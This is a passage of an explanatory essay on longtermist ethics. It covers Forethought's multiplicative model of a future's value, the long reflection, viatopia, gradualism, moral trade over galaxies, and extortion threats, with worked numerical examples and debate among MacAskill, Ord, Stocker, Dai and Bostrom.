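The mechanisms are most dangerous in combination, because a single power with a fixed goal and no rivals would lock in far more than any one of them would alone. MacAskill thinks these mechanisms are likely enough that the expected variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI disempowering humanity. He gives no calculation for this personal estimate.

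### What one error could cost

Locking in a slightly worse form would be a small loss each year, though it could add up over billions of years. In Forethought's model, where a future's value is the product of several factors, a single error could do much more damage. With five factors, the average future scores about 0.03, while one at the 99.9th percentile scores about 0.48. Half of all futures score less than 0.01, and only about 1.5% reach 0.24, half the 99.9th-percentile score. Forethought elsewhere defines the best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile, which scores about 0.64 in this model, so the typical shortfall is even larger by that standard.

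Forethought draws a comparison with a person who has money, friends and interesting work but suffers from chronic pain or severe depression. That one problem is all that keeps their life from being excellent, yet their wellbeing may be much closer to the average person's than to that of someone with no such problem.

Choosing the wrong balance between sameness and diversity could be an error of this kind. Suppose the value of a civilisation's future is the product of five factors, including happiness, freedom and diversity, and the civilisation scores 0.95 on every factor except diversity. If it fills space with copies of its happiest citizen and scores 0.05 on diversity, its future is worth about 0.04. With 0.95 for diversity, its future would have been worth about 0.77, so this one mistake loses about 95% of the value. If value were the average of the five factors, the same mistake would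 reduce it from 0.95 to 0.77, a loss of about 19%.

The copies would be unlikely to notice that they had settled on a worse form. Each would have an excellent life and nothing to complain about, and there might be nobody different enough to suggest what was missing.

A civilisation could also make the opposite mistake and insist on variety when one form is best. Suppose that variety has no value in itself, that the best form yields 10 units of value for each unit of resources, and that a varied population averages 4. Insisting on variety would then lose 60% of the possible value. Forethought says that such choices often have no safe option, because what looks like caution on one moral view is a catastrophe on another.

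### How far to trust the model

The figures depend heavily on assumptions Forethought chose for illustration. The average future scores 0.25 with two factors and about 0.001 with ten, but nobody knows how many factors there are or how to separate them. Counting friendship and love as one factor rather than two gives the average future a higher score.

The factors also need not go as low as 0. Suppose even the worst mistake about diversity, or about any other factor, only halves the value of a future. Each factor then lies between 0.5 and 1, and the average score with five factors rises to about 0.24. Someone who thinks a universe of happy copies is merely second best is in effect choosing a higher minimum for diversity, and the model can't be used to determine whether they are right.

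Most futures would still fall well short of the best ones even if the five factors were not independent. At the opposite extreme, a society's wisdom might determine all five, so that they always had the same value. The average score would then be about 0.17, and about 13% of futures would be at least half as valuable as one at the 99.9th percentile, compared with 1.5% if the factors were independent.

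A more serious gap is that no future in the model can score below 0, the score for extinction, yet a civilisation locked into terrible suffering would surely be worse than an empty universe. Allowing negative factors does not solve the problem, because the model multiplies them. If happiness and freedom were both −0.5, their product would be 0.25, so a miserable and unfree civilisation would score higher than extinction.

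The product model describes only how much good a civilisation might miss. It leaves out the harm a permanent mistake might do, because Forethought treats bad things separately elsewhere in the essay. In one illustration, the best feasible future is worth 1 on all three moral views it compares, while the worst is worth −1 on two of them and −10,000 on the third. On the third view, a 0.01% chance of the worst future would cancel out the certainty of the best one.

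### Which end points would be bad?

On the one-best view, settling permanently on any form other than the best is worse, though settling on one almost as good would hardly be a disaster. But on the linear views that most directly support the one-best view, a happy, varied civilisation that stayed around one star would rank very near the bottom.

On the many-good view, a civilisation should not settle on a form if another attainable form is better on every reasonable weighting. Ada's life and Bela's might both pass this test, in which case a civilisation that settled on either would have made no mistake about how to live. Making the choice permanent could still be a mistake, because later beings who would have preferred music might have no way to leave mathematics.

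On the starting-point view, the same outcome can be good for one species and bad for another. A future of solitary scholars, for example, might be bad for humans but good for the descendants of octopuses. If a whole civilisation had the same three operations as Mira and then made its values unchangeable, it would have settled on a form that was bad by its original standards, and nobody who still held those standards would be left to object. A follower of Lewis would ask instead what the original people would have wanted after ideal reflection, and the civilisation might have destroyed its only chance of finding out.

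The selection view predicts that competition will decide which form prevails, but it provides no standard for judging the result, so the standard has to come from another view. Someone who also holds the one-best view will expect a bad outcome unless the form that spreads fastest happens to be the best, while someone who also holds the many-good view can be content with any of the good forms. The prediction also conflicts with part of the case for lock-in, because a world government that enforced one constitution for ever would have ended that competition. The government would then be responsible for a bad result.

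## Planning without knowing the answer

A civilisation that has kept its future open still has to decide what to do in the meantime. It may need to divide up star systems, or permit some new kinds of mind and forbid others, long before anybody knows whether one form is best. The best plan depends on how likely each answer is and how much the civilisation would lose by acting on the wrong one.

### Ten forms and three plans

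Suppose there are ten candidate forms. One is worth 1, the other nine are worth 0.01 each, and nobody can tell which is which. A civilisation that picks one at random and gives it all the resources can expect a value of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109. Dividing the resources equally also yields 0.109, because a tenth of them go to the best form and nine tenths to the others. If the civilisation waits until it has a 50% chance of picking the best form, it can expect 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.505, minus any value lost by waiting.

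If all ten forms are instead worth 1, every plan scores 1 and waiting gains nothing. But if variety is also valuable, so that a future with only one form loses half its value, dividing the resources still scores 1 while any plan that ends in a single form scores 0.5.

Random choice and equal division have the same expected value when one form is best, but random choice is much riskier because it yields a value of only 0.01 nine times out of ten. A cautious planner might rank plans by the average square root of their value, which gives less weight to very good outcomes. By that measure, random choice scores 0.19 and division scores 0.33. Division does better still if value has a maximum that the best form can reach with a tenth of the resources.

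| Plan | One best | One best, cautious planner | One best, a tenth of resources enough | All equally good | All equally good, variety valuable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose at random | 0.109 | 0.19 | 0.109 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Divide equally | 0.109 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wait, then choose one | 0.505 | 0.55 | 0.505 | 1 | 0.5 |

In the simplest case, someone who cares only about reaching a near-best future would instead prefer random choice to division, because random choice has a 10% chance of reaching at least 0.9, while division is certain to fall short.

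A planner who doesn't know which case is true can weight each by its probability. If waiting loses 5% of the future's value, it is still better than acting now whenever the chance that one form is best exceeds about 12%, ignoring any value in variety. Even someone who strongly favours the many-good view could therefore have reason to wait.

The gain from 0.109 to 0.505 is an example of option value, the benefit of being able to choose later with better information. A civilisation can adopt a form while it learns and still keep this benefit, as long as the choice remains reversible. Suppose it needs 1% of its time to learn enough for an even chance of choosing correctly. If it adopts a random form meanwhile and can switch freely, it can expect 0.01 × 0.109 + 0.99 × 0.505, or about 0.501. If it creates nothing of value while it learns, it can expect 0.500.

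### The long reflection

The best-known proposal for waiting is the long reflection. The Global Priorities Institute, quoted in MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020), describes it as a period of perhaps tens of thousands of years in which civilisation works out what is ultimately valuable. Only then would it decide whether to do something irreversible, such as spreading to the stars. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* makes this the second of three stages, after humanity has made itself safe from extinction and before it sets about fulfilling its potential. Ord counts giving people the freedom to adopt very different biological forms among the steps that call for such reflection.

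William MacAskill has imagined ten billion people debating these questions for 10,000 years, which is one part in 100,000 of a billion-year future. In the ten-form example, waiting is worthwhile unless it loses more than 78% of the future's value, so a delay of that length would be well worth it if it really raised the chance of choosing correctly to 50%.

Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, objects that humanity would have to make many of the big decisions before the reflection could begin. Removing the risk of nuclear war might require a world government, but whether to have one is the kind of question people were supposed to think about first. MacAskill has suggested that the people reflecting might have enhanced intellects. But whether to enhance people is another of those questions, and enhancing them first could change the answer, as Mira's operations did. The EA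 Forum's *Long reflection* entry similarly concludes that reducing risk so often means giving up options that it may be a mistake to treat safety and reflection as separate stages.

Stocker also doubts that 500 generations would make sacrifices for people so remote from them. If the first group to settle the galaxy stood to gain a great deal, groups would be tempted to leave early, especially if they feared that others would. Suppose there is a 1% chance each century that somebody breaks the agreement and imposes a form at random. The reflection then has about a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 years, and its expected value falls from 0.505 to about 0.25. That is still more than twice the value of choosing now, but the risk of a breach could be much higher if each group expected the others to defect. Stocker thinks that only authoritarian institutions could prevent such defection.

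More computing power might shorten the wait. Stocker cites estimates that all the humans who have ever lived performed about 10³⁶ mental computations, while a planet-sized computer could perform 10⁴² a second. But building such a machine would take time, and the builders could make irreversible mistakes in the meantime. There also might be no single best answer for it to find. Following Isaiah Berlin, Stocker argues that good ways of life can be incompatible, as those of Athens and Sparta were, and that there is no single best way to organise society. If so, the civilisation is in the second case, where the only benefit of waiting is learning that it was unnecessary.

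In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Dai (2026) thinks more time would not be enough, because people are bad at philosophy, don't realise how bad they are, and are easy to manipulate. Dai proposes a long effort to correct these flaws before anyone builds extremely powerful technologies, and admits that it might fail. The ten-form example shows why overconfidence matters. If a civilisation thinks it has a 50% chance of choosing correctly but still has only a 10% chance, the expected value remains 0.109, and the civilisation also bears the losses from the delay.

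Ord replied in the comments on *The Long (Self-)Correction* that he sees Dai's project as part of the long reflection. He would ideally allow thousands of years for it, and has calculated that humanity could take up to millions of years before losing an appreciable share of what it could achieve. He says the proposal would delay only radical steps, such as building superintelligent AI or spreading through the galaxy, and that critics such as Robin Hanson are wrong to portray it as a ban on all change. He also warns against organising the process too formally, because a fixed procedure could become a trap.

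Ord's version needs less policing than a total ban, which answers part of Stocker's objection. But it doesn't remove the incentive to defect, because the technologies it would delay are the ones that would give a defector the greatest advantage. Ord and Dai both take hope from humanity's slow moral progress so far. But Dai calls that progress mysterious, and if we don't know what conditions it depends on, we can't be sure of preserving them.

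### Who pays for delay

A delay that does little harm to a civilisation can do enormous harm to the people alive at the time. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when existing people should want superintelligent AI to be built. He expects it could cure diseases and reverse ageing. About 170,000 people die every day. At that rate, about 620 billion people would die during a 10,000-year wait.

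Bostrom supposes that the average person now has 40 years left and would have about 1,400 if medicine kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If launching the AI has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, launching it now raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97%. When people can wait for safer AI, the best delay in his model is usually a few years at most, unless the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly. The longest delays occur when safety improves at an intermediate rate, because waiting is pointless if safety hardly improves and soon becomes unnecessary if it improves quickly.

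The same reasoning changes the conclusion about the ten forms. Suppose someone with 40 years left on average faces a constant risk of death and counts only the life they would lead in the chosen form. Their chance of surviving a delay of *t* years is *e*^(−*t*/40). Waiting is better for them only if the delay is shorter than about 61 years, because after that 0.505 × *e*^(−*t*/40) falls below 0.109. A civilisation that gave equal weight to everyone who might live could wait far longer.

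Bostrom deliberately leaves future generations out of this calculation. He notes that when they count too, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they reduce existential risk. People who disagree about whether to count future generations could therefore accept the same predictions and still disagree about waiting. However, healthier, longer lives don't necessarily require a permanent choice of form, so a civilisation could offer those early and delay the irreversible steps.

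Delay can also backfire. Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill favoured slowing AI development once AI begins to drive its own improvement. But he thought stopping companies from training more capable models now would let their less careful rivals catch up, leaving more parties to coordinate later.

### Viatopia

MacAskill's latest proposal, set out in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), does not require a long wait. A viatopia is a halfway stage from which society is well placed to reach a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future would look like. The essay compares this to lost travellers who don't know where they should end up but know that higher ground would give them a better view.

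In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, the forum version of the essay, MacAskill (2026) gives an optional numerical threshold for a viatopia, which is at least 50% of the value of a guaranteed best feasible future. In the ten-form example, a civilisation with an even chance of choosing correctly just qualifies, with an expected value of 50.5%, even though it is equally likely to lose 99% of the value. If all ten forms are equally good, any society safe from disaster is already a viatopia, unless variety matters and the society is likely to become uniform.

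Forethought adapts John Rawls's idea of primary goods, which are useful to people whatever else they want. For a society, these might include wealth, scientific knowledge, low risk of catastrophe, and the ability to avoid war and benefit from trade. Forethought adds conditions for choosing well, such as keeping many futures possible and letting better arguments win over time. The long reflection is one kind of viatopia, and MacAskill suggests Nozick's framework of many communities could be another. He now thinks reflection might not take many calendar years, because advanced AI could do so much thinking in a short time.

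According to Robert Wiblin's summary of the 80,000 Hours interview, MacAskill compares the task to that of the American Constitutional Convention. Its members set up a way of making decisions that left room for experiment, rather than deciding the outcome themselves. A society that took this approach to posthuman forms might guarantee that people could try new forms and leave them, while requiring broad agreement before anyone made a form permanent.

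David Mathers, a reader of the forum version, asks why people who are so bad at describing utopia should be better at describing viatopia. One answer is that describing viatopia requires less knowledge. A planner doesn't need to know which form is best to see that a civilisation able to abandon a bad form is better placed than one that cannot. The objection is stronger against the 50% threshold, because nobody can tell whether a society has reached it without some idea of which futures are good and how likely they are.

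Dai raises a harder problem in the same discussion, which is that a society cannot easily arrange for better arguments to win when its members disagree about which arguments are better. It might need a method of settling philosophical questions that everybody found convincing enough to accept. Without one, leaders could describe their own victory as the success of better arguments. Forethought's other conditions are less open to this abuse, because it is much easier to check whether people can still leave a form than whether they were right to choose it.

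### Steady improvement

Some people would stop searching for a destination. Karl Popper recommended "piecemeal engineering", or dealing with the most urgent problems one at a time. The futurist Kevin Kelly later called a similar outlook "protopianism". Forethought agrees with them that utopian plans have a bad record, since later generations have often found earlier utopias repellent.

Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* gives a reason to expect such plans to fail. It argues that people discover what is worth caring about by living in different ways, so no planner can collect this knowledge and calculate the best future from it. Markets, common law and science work because they let people use scattered knowledge without anyone collecting it all. If this is right, posthumans would learn more about a form by living in it than by debating it in advance.

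Suppose a civilisation in the ten-form example tries each form for 1% of its time, can see how good each one is, and then keeps the best. Its expected value is then 0.1 × 0.109 + 0.9 × 1, or about 0.91, far more than the 0.505 from waiting. But this assumes every trial is reversible and nobody's standards change during the trials. If the first form made its users want to keep it for ever, as some of Mira's operations might, the expected value would be only 0.109.

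MacAskill compares piecemeal improvement to an algorithm that always moves uphill, and so can get stuck on a lower peak. He adds that the arrival of very powerful AI would bring many huge problems at once, and that a rule of solving the most urgent one first doesn't settle whether to speed up to cure diseases or slow down to become wiser.

A reader called Simon asks where the two approaches would recommend different actions, since piecemeal reformers also want wealth, knowledge and safety. They could differ over a profitable enhancement that nobody could undo. A reformer who looked only at present problems might permit it because it helped people now, while someone aiming for viatopia would count the lost options against it. A reformer who treated the loss of options as an urgent problem would agree with the person aiming for viatopia, so the two approaches need not conflict.

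Simon also suggests that markets could lead to a good future if governments prevented monopoly and taxed harmful side effects. Ord replies that even a perfect market guarantees only an outcome where nobody can gain without somebody else losing, and that could include one person thriving while eight billion are miserable. Simon accepts that redistribution would also be needed. Redistribution would matter a great deal for posthumans, because a market provides the forms that people can pay for, and a being with no money would have little influence on which forms existed.

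A commenter on Dai's essay suggests a more cautious gradualism, which would start with changes that almost nobody would call wrong, such as ending poverty, and never pursue any one set of values to its limit. The commenter also considers tying future values to those of people alive in 2026, but recognises that earlier civilisations would have used the same rule to preserve religious duties and the obedience of wives. On the linear views that support the one-best view, a civilisation that followed this gradualism for ever would miss nearly all the value it might have had. Gradualism makes more sense as a policy until someone knows which view is right.

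### Dividing the galaxies

People who never agree on the best form may still be able to make a deal. In a moral trade, each party gives up something it values little for something it thinks makes the world better. In Forethought's small-scale example, Annie cares about recycling and Bob cares about litter. Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops littering, and both think the world has improved.

The same could happen with whole galaxies. Suppose one group wants common-sense utopia and would be satisfied with the Milky Way, while a group of total utilitarians wants as much happiness as possible and doesn't mind where. If the first group takes the Milky Way and the second takes every other galaxy within reach, the first gets everything it wants and the second gives up almost nothing, without either having to persuade the other.

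This works so well because the first group wants only a limited amount. Suppose instead that ten equally powerful groups are each convinced that a different form is worth 1 and the others 0.01, and each wants as much of its own form as possible. Dividing the galaxies equally gives every group 0.109 by its own standards, and no trade can make all ten better off than that.

Two groups with unlimited wants can still gain if one design serves both. Suppose one group values only understanding, the other values only companionship, and each controls half the resources. On the frontier that bulges outward, separate specialists would average 5 units of each good per being, while the balanced design gives 7.1. On the frontier that bends inward, the balanced design gives only 2.5, so the groups do better with separate specialists. Forethought calls something that satisfies two moral views at once a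 "hybrid good", but doubts that groups with very specific and unlimited aims would often find one.

Groups with similar views can find it harder to trade with each other than groups with little in common. Forethought imagines that Annie and Bob both care most about worship but believe in different gods, while Claudia cares about the environment. Either believer could make a good trade with Claudia, but no act of worship would satisfy both Annie and Bob. Two groups would be in the same position if they agreed that there is one best posthuman form but disagreed about which one it is.

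The timing of a bargain matters too, because people who are not yet rich may happily trade away distant galaxies for health and comfort. Once they have those things, they may start wanting galaxies for their own sake, which would make the same bargain harder to strike. Majority voting could also prevent trades, if a majority banned a form that it cared little about but that a minority thought was the best of all.

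### Who takes part, and who keeps their word

Trade can help the right moral view only if somebody with power holds it. Suppose each powerful person independently has a 10% chance of holding it. The chance that at least one of them does is 10% with one ruler, 65% with ten powerful people, and 96% with thirty. People who rose to power in the same way would probably make similar mistakes, so the gain from adding more would be smaller than these figures suggest.

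In the 80,000 Hours interview, MacAskill argues for distributing power widely because any single ruler would probably be wrong about ethics and would hear too little disagreement to find out. He concedes that it isn't unreasonable to want fewer powerful actors during a dangerous period, since each additional actor might cause a catastrophe.

Even if some people hold the right view, the future may lose most of its possible value. Forethought guesses that people with altruistic aims will be about ten times as common among those with unlimited wants as in the whole population. If one person in 1,000 held the right view, about one in 100 of those still bargaining for distant galaxies would hold it. With equal power and no hybrid goods, they would get about 1% of those galaxies, and on a linear view the future would have only a little more than 1% of its possible value.

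The parties must also keep their agreements after they have settled galaxies too far apart to supervise one another. Forethought thinks that advanced AI could make contracts unbreakable, much as it could preserve a constitution. But a contract binds only those who sign it. In the interview, MacAskill describes a million people who mostly want copies of themselves but care slightly about some common good. If they all agree to contribute, each gives up one dollar and sees a million dollars spent on the good, but each would do better by refusing to sign and letting the others pay.

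Beings who can edit their own minds could go further and remove their concern for the common good before the bargaining began. They would then have no reason to sign, and if everyone did this, the good they had all once wanted would be lost. MacAskill thinks a government able to compel contributions might be necessary, which would bring back some of the risks of concentrated power.

He also describes a more speculative solution by his colleague Tom Davidson. If the universe is large enough, it contains vast numbers of beings who reason much as we do. On some theories of rational choice, each has a reason to contribute because its decision to do so is evidence that the others will too. MacAskill finds this encouraging but refuses to rely on it, since both the theory and the cosmology are controversial. He also worries that the good these beings have in common might be merely useful, as knowledge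 is, rather than good in itself.

### Threats

The differences in values that make trade possible also make extortion possible. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless he hands over some of his resources. Whether he gives in or not, Bob will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed. In a society of designed minds, she could create beings just to threaten to hurt them.

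Even rare threats could outweigh the benefits of trade. Suppose people use 99% of all resources well and 1% to carry out threats, and each unit of harm counts a hundred times as heavily as a unit of good. The total is 0.99 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, slightly worse than extinction. Forethought expects trade to make a mostly-great future likely despite some threats only if value has a ceiling, goods can cancel out bads, and bads don't weigh very heavily. If people could prevent threats, trade would probably also be enough on the other views Forethought considers, except linear ones.

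Forethought therefore recommends trying hard to prevent such threats, even if this requires considerable sacrifice, and giving a small share of resources to moral views that are easy to satisfy. It admits that it has not studied threats in depth, and says that researchers publish little on the subject because drawing attention to it could make threats more likely. Groups that expected to gain from making threats would have no reason to accept a law against extortion, which would be the obvious remedy. Groups with decent values are less likely to make threats, and could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody ever carried out a threat.
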